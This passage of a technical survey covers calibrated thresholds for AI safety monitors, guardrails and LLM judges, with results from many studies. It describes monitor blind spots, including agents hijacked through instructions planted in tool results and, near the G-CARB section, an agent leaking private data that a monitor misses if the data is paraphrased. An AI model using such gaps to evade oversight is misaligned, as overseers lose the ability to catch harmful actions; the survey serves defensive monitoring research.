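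The proof of conformal risk control fails here because it assumes that more caution never raises a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, because a search over many thresholds can stop at one that looks good by luck. Suppose 50 candidate thresholds all have a true error rate of 15%, the target is 10%, and there are 99 calibration cases. Each candidate has about a 6% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the effect is usually milder.

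Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adapts the method to selective error by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer and ε to an abstention. (Chow's rule uses the same losses, with c = ε.) The average loss is at most ε exactly when the selective error is at most ε. He proves that the method misses its target only by an amount that depends on its stability, meaning how much the losses change when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set.

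Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among the answered cases. The estimated correction was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable. The corrected version therefore has strong evidence to support it but not yet a full guarantee.

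*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) proves a cruder bound that needs no estimate of stability. With m candidate thresholds and n independent cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), provided that the most cautious threshold meets the target. For 100 candidates, the bound on this excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. The paper also shows that the order of the bound can't be improved in general for this selection rule. For selective error, the excess must be divided by the acceptance rate, so it doubles if the model answers only half the cases.

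### Learn then Test

Learn then Test treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The engineers list candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its selective error is above ε. If the model answers n_τ calibration cases at threshold τ and gets k of them wrong, the p-value is

P(Bin(n_τ, ε) ≤ k),

the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n_τ answers if the true error rate were exactly ε. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold meets the target.

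The more thresholds the engineers test, the more likely a bad one is to pass by chance, so they need a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed sequence testing is usually less conservative. The engineers test the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from high to low, each at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. They can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. With either correction, the probability that every passing threshold meets the target is at least 1 − δ, so the overseer may pick the one with the highest acceptance rate.

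Suppose the target error rate is 5%, δ is 5%, and at one threshold the model answers 600 calibration cases and gets 15 wrong. The p-value is about 0.0016, which is small enough for fixed sequence testing if the earlier thresholds passed. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni correction would require 0.0005, so this threshold would fail.

A rise in selective error partway down the sequence can end the search early. The model then abstains more than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds. Very high thresholds are also a problem because the model answers too few cases there to prove anything. In the example with 19 actions, the seven most confident answers were all correct, but their p-value for a 10% target is 0.9^7 = 0.48. In an ImageNet experiment, the inventors of Learn then Test left out thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images.

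The method can control several error rates at once, including the error rate of each verdict, which class-conditional coverage does not control. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from an open-source library, applies it to a judge that labels answers as hallucinated or not and abstains when its score falls between two cut-offs. The targets were that at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts be correct and that the judge abstain on at most 20% of answers, all with 90% confidence. The resulting cut-offs were 0.40 and 0.50. On test data, 88.0% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 92.3% of "not hallucinated" verdicts were correct, and the judge abstained on 7.7% of answers.

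When the cut-offs only had to meet the targets on the calibration data, with no safety margin, the judge never abstained. These cut-offs also met the targets on the test data, although only 81.6% of the "hallucinated" verdicts were correct. In this example, the safety margin therefore led to abstentions without preventing a missed target. The judge's scores were simulated, and half the answers were hallucinated by design. If hallucinations were rarer in deployment, a smaller share of the "hallucinated" verdicts would be correct.

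### Combining abstention with prediction sets

When there are many possible labels, a model can abstain on the hardest cases and return small sets for the rest. Selective conformal risk control, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to choose the labels in their sets. Accepted cases tend to be easier, so they aren't exchangeable with the full calibration set. The method therefore applies the acceptance rule to the calibration cases too and calibrates the sets only on those that pass. For a target ε, at least ⌈1/ε⌉ − 1 calibration cases must pass.

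In the exact version, the acceptance threshold depends on the new case as well as the calibration cases, so the system has to recompute it every time. A second version computes both thresholds only once, but its guarantee holds with high probability and its sets are slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Xu and colleagues set this version to accept 70% of the images with an error rate of 10%. The sets missed the true label for about 9.6% of the accepted images and contained 2.5 labels on average.

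This combination helps a monitor with two labels less than it seems to. An accepted action can still get the set {safe, unsafe}, so the error rate among the accepted singletons may again exceed the target. The rejected actions have no guarantee and need to be handled another way, such as by human review.

### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

A guarantee on selective error doesn't determine how many cases the model will answer, which depends on how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy a but accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If the ideal classifier accepts a fraction c of cases, its accuracy on them is 100% when c ≤ a and a/c when c is larger. The monitor in the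 running example gets 16 of 19 actions right, so an ideal ranking would let it answer 84% of them without an error, but its actual ranking lets it answer only 37%.

Rabanser and Papernot call the difference in accuracy at each acceptance rate the selective-classification gap, and bound it by a sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error + optimisation error and shift.

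Bayes noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases because the input doesn't settle the label, as when a transcript leaves the user's consent unclear. Approximation error is the extra error of the actual classifier compared with the best possible one. The paper's formula for this term is zero for some wrong verdicts, and the bound can then fail, but the bound holds if the term is defined as the paper's text describes it. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average probability of a correct answer among the fraction c of cases where that probability is highest, minus the same average among the cases actually accepted. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. The last term covers imperfect training and differences between training and deployment data. The terms influence each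 other and need not add up to the gap, so an engineer can't use them to determine exactly how much each cause contributes.

The experiments varied these causes one at a time. On image datasets, the gap was smaller for larger networks and wider for images that human labellers disagreed on. It also grew as the researchers corrupted test photographs more severely, and when a cancer detector was tested on images from a new hospital.

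Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller set of tests on Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the gap was 10.7 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 8.2 points for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, it was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this contrast to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains hard questions that have a clear answer.

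### Why rescaling confidence doesn't help

People often correct an overconfident model by rescaling its confidence to match its actual accuracy. If the rescaling preserves the order of the cases, the model accepts the same cases at every acceptance rate, and the trade-off curve does not change. In the running example, the wrong answer with confidence 0.91 ranks above nine correct ones. An order-preserving rescaling that lowers 0.91 to 0.70 also lowers the confidence of those nine to 0.70 or less.

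Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two labels whose raw scores differ by Δ, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). This increases with Δ whatever the value of T, so the ranking of cases by confidence never changes. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of some cases, but Rabanser and Papernot found the effect was small. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it made the stated confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged.

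Rescaling still helps an overseer who uses Chow's rule, which needs correct probabilities. To answer more cases at the same error rate, though, the monitor needs a score that ranks the cases better, and that requires information beyond the original confidence. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for whether a ranking can be improved. They train a small second model on the classifier's internal features to predict which of its answers are wrong. If the second model predicts the errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score leaves out. On CIFAR-100, the second model predicted errors better than ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence did, but little better than the confidence of the five-network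 average.

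## How well do calibrated safety classifiers and live monitors perform?

A live monitor checks an AI system's output as the system produces it and can raise an alarm after any sentence, reply or action, so each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each step of a safe run has an independent 5% chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% over twenty. A guarantee on the false-alarm rate at each step is therefore of little use to an overseer who has to investigate every run that sets off an alarm.

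### One threshold for a whole run

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate on whole runs instead. In their monitor, a second model called the verifier reads the prompt and everything the language model has produced so far. After step t it gives a probability s_t that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

s_t < λ.

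The threshold λ is the same at every step, so a run sets off an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. Each run therefore counts as one calibration case, regardless of how many steps it has or how much those steps depend on each other. To limit false alarms, the researchers choose λ using only safe runs, with either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound.

They compared this with e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) introduced in *E-valuator*. It computes how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

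M_t = p(s₁, …, s_t | failing) / p(s₁, …, s_t | successful).

If engineers knew both probabilities exactly, Ville's inequality would guarantee that M_t reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long the runs are. In practice they have to estimate the ratio, with a small classifier for each step. The main version of e-valuator therefore uses a separate group of successful runs and sets its threshold from the highest value M_t reaches in each, instead of relying on the inequality.

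The first comparison used MATH, a set of competition problems, and treated a wrong final answer as the unsafe outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The verifier was a reward model trained to score individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Both ways of choosing a single threshold and the main version of e-valuator kept false alarms within their targets. The version that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm targets on Mistral's answers, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio.

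The single threshold with a confidence bound detected about as many wrong answers as the main version of e-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the answer. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the wrong answers that each monitor detects, so a monitor that also detects some difficult cases late will have a longer average delay.

Sadhuka and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of single thresholds. They tested e-valuator on six datasets of mathematics and question answering, comparing it with, among other methods, a single threshold on the verifier's raw scores, calibrated in the same way. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, e-valuator detected 78% of failing runs at a 40% false alarm target, while the single threshold detected only 36%. The single threshold raised false alarms in 12% of successful runs, well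 below the 40% allowed.

The type of score may explain part of this disagreement. The e-valuator study's verifier for tool-using agents was Claude Haiku 3.5, which wrote its probabilities as text. Models that do this tend to repeat a few round numbers, and a threshold can't separate runs with the same score. The verifiers in the newer study supplied continuous probabilities.

Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated their monitor on unsafe runs, to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. (They write that e-valuator can't do this, but its inventors point out that it could if the two hypotheses were swapped.) In the MATH experiment, the missed-detection rate stayed within its target, but a low target caused many false alarms, more for Claude Haiku than for Mistral. Claude made few mistakes, so there were fewer wrong answers to calibrate on. Its mistakes may also have been harder to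 tell from correct work.

### The signal sets the limit

The same calibration gave very different results in two tests with different verifiers. The first used FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges with a language model, some of them harmful. The verifier had been trained on that dataset to spot harm token by token, and the monitor detected nearly all the harmful outputs. The second used conversations in which Anthropic's red-teamers had tried to make a model misbehave, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as the verifier. False alarms stayed within their targets in both tests, but detection levelled off below 80% in the second. Llama Guard's lack of specific training may be only part of the reason, because the tests also used different kinds of data.

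In a further experiment on Mistral's mathematics answers, Schirmer and colleagues changed only the signal, replacing the external verifier with the lowest log-probability that Mistral had assigned to any token in each step. This signal takes almost no extra computation, but it detected fewer errors. At a false alarm target of 30%, which allows a monitor to interrupt up to 30% of correct answers, it detected about half of the wrong answers, while the external verifier detected more than 90%.

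A signal that ranks cases well on average can still perform badly at the threshold an overseer needs. Gao tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and measured their ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one. On two benchmarks, monitors that combined a probe with information from the text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but detected only 64.2% and 71.9% of the target cases when their thresholds were calibrated for at most 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in tool results can hijack an agent, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas detection at a low false-alarm rate depends on how many unsafe cases score higher than nearly all the safe ones.

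*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, to state the limit in general form. For any fixed information about an action, each missed-detection rate has a lowest possible false alarm rate, and no threshold, ensemble or wrapper that uses only this information can do better. Calibration chooses a point on this trade-off curve but does not change the curve. If the false alarm rates along it are high, the monitor may be able to meet a strict limit on missed detections only by blocking everything.

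Engineers need a better signal to move the curve, and choosing a guard model for its accuracy may not provide one. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was overconfident, even though it was among the strongest classifiers they tested. It made some of its errors with more than 90% confidence, and a confidence threshold is least likely to catch those.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the error guarantee into the search for a signal. Its method, LeBet, combines simple observations into rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". It looks for rules that fire rarely in runs that need no intervention and often in the others. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, LeBet saved 34.46% of a small coding agent's tokens by stopping some runs early. The share of correct results among the remaining runs rose from 18.33%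 to 21.59%, but LeBet also stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages are consistent with a test of 120 runs in which it stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. If so, the false alarm rate is based on only three stopped runs.

### Why ten distinct scores are too few

The signal can also be too coarse for the threshold an overseer wants. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used conformal p-values to decide what an email filter should do with each message. They trained BERT, a small language model, on about 26,000 emails and compared it as a classifier with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked only for the probability that an email was phishing.

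For each new email, the filter computes the p-value of the label "legitimate" from 2,000 legitimate calibration emails. The lower the p-value, the stricter the action:

| p-value | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Deliver without review |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Send to an analyst |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Send to a specialist |
| 0.005 or less | Block automatically, with the option to reverse |

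The guarantee is that, on average, at most 10% of legitimate emails go to an analyst or a stricter tier, at most 1% go to a specialist or get blocked, and at most 0.5% get blocked. It doesn't cover the unwanted emails. About 71% of those were ordinary spam, and the rest were phishing.

Bista and colleagues compared the 1% conformal limit with a threshold tuned for the same target on separate validation emails. For Claude, the tuned threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and the conformal one 0.8%. The conformal threshold also lowered recall, the share of unwanted emails flagged, from 93.8% to 87.5%. Among 10,000 emails of which 200 are unwanted, it would raise 78 false alarms instead of 392 and catch 175 unwanted emails instead of 188. For GPT-4o, it cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too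 low to deploy.

Recall fell so far because GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores to the whole collection. Claude gave 11 and BERT 1,176. A filter with a fixed threshold has to flag all the emails that share a score, or none of them. One possible cut-off for GPT-4o flags 0.1% of legitimate emails, and the next flags 1.5%. A 1% limit rules out the second, so the filter has to give up the 32% of unwanted emails that lie between the two. The effect is visible when the target changes:

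| Target for false alarms | BERT: recall (false alarms) | Claude Sonnet 4: recall (false alarms) | GPT-4o: recall (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 99.2% (0.3%) | 72.9% (0.2%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |
| 10% | 100% (9.7%) | 97.0% (6.0%) | 95.3% (6.7%) |

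Ties probably also explain why the tuned thresholds overshot. Claude scored about 0.8% of legitimate emails above a certain value and another 3.2% exactly at it. That value is therefore the 99th percentile, and a rule that flags every email at or above it flags 4% of legitimate emails. In the conformal p-value, tied calibration emails count as at least as suspicious as the new one, so the conformal filter flags none of the tied emails. Two common ways of rescaling the scores gave the same result as the tuned threshold, because they can't separate tied emails either. Bista and colleagues point out that someone who knew the test labels could get the conformal result with an ordinary threshold on the raw scores.

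More distinct scores help only if they carry information. Sampling one randomly varying answer per email from GPT-4o produced 33 distinct scores, but conformal recall was only 28.5%. Averaging three such answers gave 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. Breaking ties at random gave a recall of 80.0%, but the decision for 17.2% of emails then depended on a random number, so the decision for the same email could change from day to day.

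The researchers also calibrated on legitimate emails from one archive and tested on another. With a 1% false alarm target, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails when calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% when the archives were swapped, and Claude stayed within the target both ways. This test changed only the legitimate emails. A new kind of phishing would not affect the false alarm guarantee, but it could lower recall without changing the false alarm rate. The high recall figures may also be optimistic, because a simple text classifier could identify an email's archive 97.7% of the time, and BERT may partly have learned to do the same.

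Some AI judges return only "block" or "allow", which leaves no score to threshold. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose between system prompts instead. The simpler of their two methods generates a pool of prompts from training data and uses held-out attacks to compute an upper confidence bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate. It then picks the prompt that lets the most harmless requests through, among those whose bound is below the target. Certifying a single prompt for a 5% target with 95% confidence takes at least 59 attacks, even if the prompt misses none. A Bonferroni correction for a pool of 20 prompts raises this to 117. The selected prompts stayed within their targets on new cases from four datasets of prompt injection and information leaks.

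### Estimating whether a verdict is correct

When a guardrail returns only a verdict, a second model can supply a confidence score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses companies that have such a guardrail and whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' messages. The second model reads the message and the verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, and the system abstains if that probability is too low. When there are only two labels, judging a verdict wrong amounts to choosing the other label, so the second model is in effect another safety classifier.

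The researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary messages. They trained the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The three guardrails were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, averaged over the datasets. With the best second model for each guardrail, the system could accept between 23.8% and 36.1% of verdicts at a 10% error rate, and between 37.5% and 52.0% at a 15% error rate. About two-thirds or more of the verdicts would still need another check at the 10% error rate.

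These figures have no guarantee, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test labels. A company without labelled messages of its own would have to set the threshold in advance. It couldn't rely on the stated probabilities, which differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points even in the best case. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts, and warn against using them to estimate a guardrail's accuracy in production.

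The gain was also smaller for better guardrails. When GPT-5.4 acted as the second model, it judged whether each guardrail verdict was correct. Its judgments were up to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming every verdict is right for the weakest guardrail, and up to 14 points more accurate for the strongest. In this version, GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect", so the abstention results come from smaller models that supply probabilities.

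### Harm that arises from several steps

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows why controlling the error of each step isn't enough. In its example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each action may be permitted on its own. If the calibration labels describe each action separately, all three are labelled safe, and a monitor can have a missed-detection rate of zero by those labels while the data leaks.

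Labelling the final email as harmful helps, but a limit on the average share of harmful actions can still allow a leak in every run. Suppose every run has 20 actions and only the last one leaks data. Then 5% of actions are harmful, so a monitor that allows everything meets a 5% limit.

The monitor also has to see the earlier actions. Suppose a share p of runs are harmful, and that harmful and harmless runs look identical to the monitor up to and including the email. It must then let the email through with the same probability q in both. The share of runs that cause harm is pq, so keeping it at or below α requires

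q ≤ α/p.

If 20% of runs are harmful and the limit is 5%, the monitor can let through at most a quarter of the emails, so it must stop at least three-quarters of the harmless ones.

Yu and colleagues calibrate on whole runs with what they call a harm ledger. Before calibration, they define which events count as harm, such as private data reaching an outside recipient. A run has a loss of 1 if any such event occurs before the monitor stops it, and 0 otherwise. A more permissive threshold lets the run continue for longer and can never undo an event, so the loss meets the condition for conformal risk control. The resulting bound applies to the share of runs with a recorded harm, and the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. (*CASEL*, another system for deciding which agent actions to execute, handles the same dependence by taking only one record per run for calibration, as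 *CASEL* (2026) explains.)

They tested this on 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. A monitor calibrated on the share of harmful steps kept that share at 2.7% for the first model, within its 5% limit, but 13.3% of the runs still caused harm, the same as with no monitor. A monitor calibrated on the ledger kept the average share of harmful runs within every limit tested. The two monitors differed in how much history they saw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ledger.

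The "G" in G-CARB stands for a graph of how the agent's actions depend on each other. The graph links two actions when, for example, the later one reuses a file identifier or an exact piece of text from the earlier one. When the agent proposes to send something out, the scorer receives only the records on a path from a private source to that action. In the certificate example, it receives the certificate, the note and the email, but not the unrelated work in between. The ledger still covers everything the agent has done.

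On AgentDojo, this selection roughly halved the number of records the scorer had to read at limits of 5% and 10%. With the first model and a 5% limit, the agent also finished 10 percentage points more of its tasks on its own than when the scorer read the whole history. But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well. The agent still finished only about 17% of its tasks, compared with 44% without a monitor. With the second model and the same limit, it finished almost none, because the monitor stopped nearly every run.

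The graph had a clearer advantage in runs that the researchers constructed for this test. They paired 80 leaks with 240 harmless runs that resembled them, such as one in which the agent reads private data and then sends out an unrelated public document. Every version of the monitor stopped all the leaks. The versions that saw only the current action or a random selection of records also stopped two-thirds of the harmless runs, and the version that saw the whole history stopped one-third. The version with the graph stopped none of them. When the researchers removed both the identifiers and the matching text that connect the actions, the monitor no longer stopped any leaks. An agent that paraphrased the private data could have the same effect, and exact matching could leave such a leak out of the ledger too.

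All these results come from replaying logged runs. Replay is accurate here only because the monitor ends a run at the first action it rejects and hands control to a person or a sandbox. A monitor that blocks an action and lets the agent try another changes the rest of the run. Ray shows that scores and logs from unmonitored runs may then not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness, so engineers have to test such a monitor by running the agent with it in place.

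## Can a reward model or an AI judge decline to rank two answers?

An AI judge that compares two answers, A and B, usually has to name a winner. Conformal prediction lets it return a set of labels instead. If the judge gives A a probability p of being better, the nonconformity score is 1 − p for "A" and p for "B". The set contains each label whose score is at or below the threshold, so it can be {A}, {B} or {A, B}. With {A, B}, the judge declines to rank the answers. The correct label is normally the answer most human annotators preferred.

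A reward model scores each answer separately. The usual training method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, turns the two rewards into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the threshold q is at least 0.5, both labels stay in the set if the rewards differ by at most ln(q/(1 − q)). In the running example, q is 0.64, so this limit is 0.58. A reward model can therefore decline to rank two answers without retraining, because the rule only requires comparing the difference between their rewards with this limit.

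The labels "A" and "B" are only positions, so if engineers shuffle the order, each is correct for about half of the pairs. Unlike "unsafe", neither label is rare, so one threshold is enough. But position can sway a judge. *SCOPE*, a 2026 method by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, therefore has the judge compare each pair twice, in opposite orders, and combines the results. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever answer comes first. Its two probabilities for answer A are then 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, so with q at 0.5 or more the set is {A, B}. With a single comparison, the same judge would have named a winner with 90% confidence.

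### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced the approach that later work on abstaining judges builds on. The judge picks a winner only if its confidence is at least λ, a threshold chosen by fixed sequence testing on a few hundred human-labelled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, this keeps the selective error, which is the share of the judge's picks that differ from the human majority's, at or below α.

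The acceptance rate depends on the confidence score, and the usual scores were poor. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answers from chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs, but its probabilities differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number was no better.

Jung and colleagues replaced these scores with simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and average the five probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 0.5 and the confidence is low. This cut GPT-4's calibration error to under 10 points. It also improved how verdicts were ranked by confidence, which rescaling can't do. For GPT-4, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence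 than a wrong one rose from 64% to 72%. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, it rose from 46%, which is worse than guessing, to 63%.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the annotators' views. When the researchers gave the example judgments random labels as a control, GPT-4's calibration error on AlpacaEval still fell from 22 points to 11, which is most of the improvement. Varying the prompt and averaging therefore helps by itself. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, random labels again gave most of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking.

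The full method passes pairs along a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and if GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no verdict. The researchers tested this on TL;DR with 500 calibration pairs, a target of 90% agreement and δ = 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the 90% target |
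|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, always names a winner | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on the calibration pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods accepted nearly the same share of pairs, but the one without a statistical margin missed the target in more than half of the splits. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chat assistants, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs at an 85% target. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs.

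Because of the repeated prompts, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost nearly three times as much on Chatbot Arena as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator per judge, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still accepted 60.9% of pairs.

For a million pairs of summaries, the TL;DR result would mean about 557,000 verdicts and 443,000 pairs with no verdict. Up to 55,700 of the verdicts could contradict the human majority. The cascade tended to abstain where human annotators also disagreed, so a dataset built from its verdicts would contain few close calls. If annotators prefer confident answers to true ones, a judge that shares that preference can also meet the agreement target while choosing incorrect answers.

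### Searching before abstaining

On a factual question, a judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that searches the web before it abstains. This judge marks a single answer as true or false instead of comparing two. It issues its first verdict if its uncertainty is at most a threshold, t₁. Otherwise it reads the top three search results, judges the answer again, and abstains if its new uncertainty is above a second threshold, t₂.

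The researchers tested four small open-weight judges on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, using half of the questions for calibration. At a 5% error target, the judges gave a verdict on between 0% and 21% of answers, depending on the judge, the benchmark and the model that wrote the answers. At a 20% target, the range was 14% to 100%. Searching sometimes made a large difference, raising acceptance from 7% to 82% when Qwen3-8B judged answers to the Natural Questions benchmark at the 20% target. For 14% to 29% of answers, however, the search results made the judge less certain.

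The proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the method searches for the best pair on the calibration data. The paper offers a Bonferroni correction for this search, but 1,000 calibration cases can give up to a million pairs. With that many pairs, a 5% error target and 95% confidence, the judge would need at least 328 calibration verdicts without an error, compared with 59 for a single pair.

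Even without the correction, the error rate averaged over 100 random splits stayed at or below the target in every configuration. But the guarantee limits how often a single calibration set leads to a bad threshold, and an average over splits does not show that. These error rates are also measured against labels from a language model that compared each answer with a reference.

Some guarantees for abstaining judges are weaker than they sound. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide whether a system should release an answer, abstain or escalate. The loss counts only cases where the system acts and the answer is bad, so the method limits P(acts and is wrong), which can be much smaller than P(wrong | acts). If a system acts on 20% of cases and the limit is 5%, up to a quarter of its actions may be wrong.

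Any confidence threshold also misses cases where the judge is confident but shouldn't be. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that pick a side even when the evidence both supports and refutes a claim on which the verdict depends. These judges were allowed to withhold a verdict but did so too rarely. In the paper's remedy, a panel of AI judges proposes a verdict and a separate controller decides whether to release it.

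### When a rating interval is too wide

Many judges rate answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 5, and the prediction set is then an interval. In the simplest version, the nonconformity score is the distance |ŷ − y| between the judge's rating ŷ and the human rating y. The interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q, where q is the calibrated threshold. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine methods that are more flexible and derive the interval from the judge's scores for every possible rating.

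Two of these methods are conformalised quantile regression (CQR), which predicts a low and a high rating and then shifts both by a calibrated margin, and R2CCP, which first estimates a probability for each part of the scale. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 90% target, they gave the following results.

| What the judge rates | R2CCP: average width (coverage) | CQR: average width (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
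| Consistency of a summary with its source | 0.69 (90.9%) | 1.15 (94.2%) |
| Relevance of a summary | 1.97 (89.7%) | 2.09 (90.9%) |
| Coherence of a summary | 2.62 (89.6%) | 2.87 (93.2%) |
| Reasoning about school mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.15 (85.1%) | 3.53 (95.7%) |
| Reasoning about a text (DROP) | 2.43 (84.7%) | 3.82 (96.7%) |

The scale is only 4 points wide, so an interval of 3.82 points rules out almost nothing. An overseer can rank two answers by their intervals only if the intervals don't overlap, and two intervals on this scale must overlap if each is wider than 2 points. The judge could never place one answer above another at the average widths for coherence and reasoning. It could for consistency, although narrow intervals may also arise because people gave most summaries a similar rating, which would leave little to rank.

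If the two intervals don't overlap, the ranking they imply can be wrong only when at least one of them misses the true rating. With 90% coverage, each interval misses at most 10% of the time, so the chance of producing a wrong ranking is at most 20%. Calibrating directly on pairs of answers avoids this doubling. A pass mark is easier to apply than a ranking, because a single interval only has to fall on one side of a fixed mark. If the overseer accepts answers rated 3 or higher, an interval from 3.2 to 4.9 is enough to accept the answer, but an interval from 2.5 to 4.2 is inconclusive because it includes ratings on both sides of the mark.

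Some methods produced narrower intervals but fell short of the 90% coverage target. On DROP, the intervals from a method called CHR had an average width of 1.86 but covered only 69% of the human ratings. The calibration and test cases came from random splits of one dataset, so a correctly calibrated method would have averaged at least about 90% over the 30 splits. The 21-point shortfall is too large to be due to chance and probably comes from the implementation.

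Sheng and colleagues also round the ends of each interval to valid ratings. If ratings must be whole numbers, the interval from 2.2 to 3.9 can shrink to the single rating 3 without losing coverage, or grow to cover 2 to 4 as a precaution. They suggest using the interval's midpoint as the judge's score, and their results indicate that it matches human ratings better than the raw score does. The midpoint has no guarantee of its own, and in the simplest version it equals ŷ.

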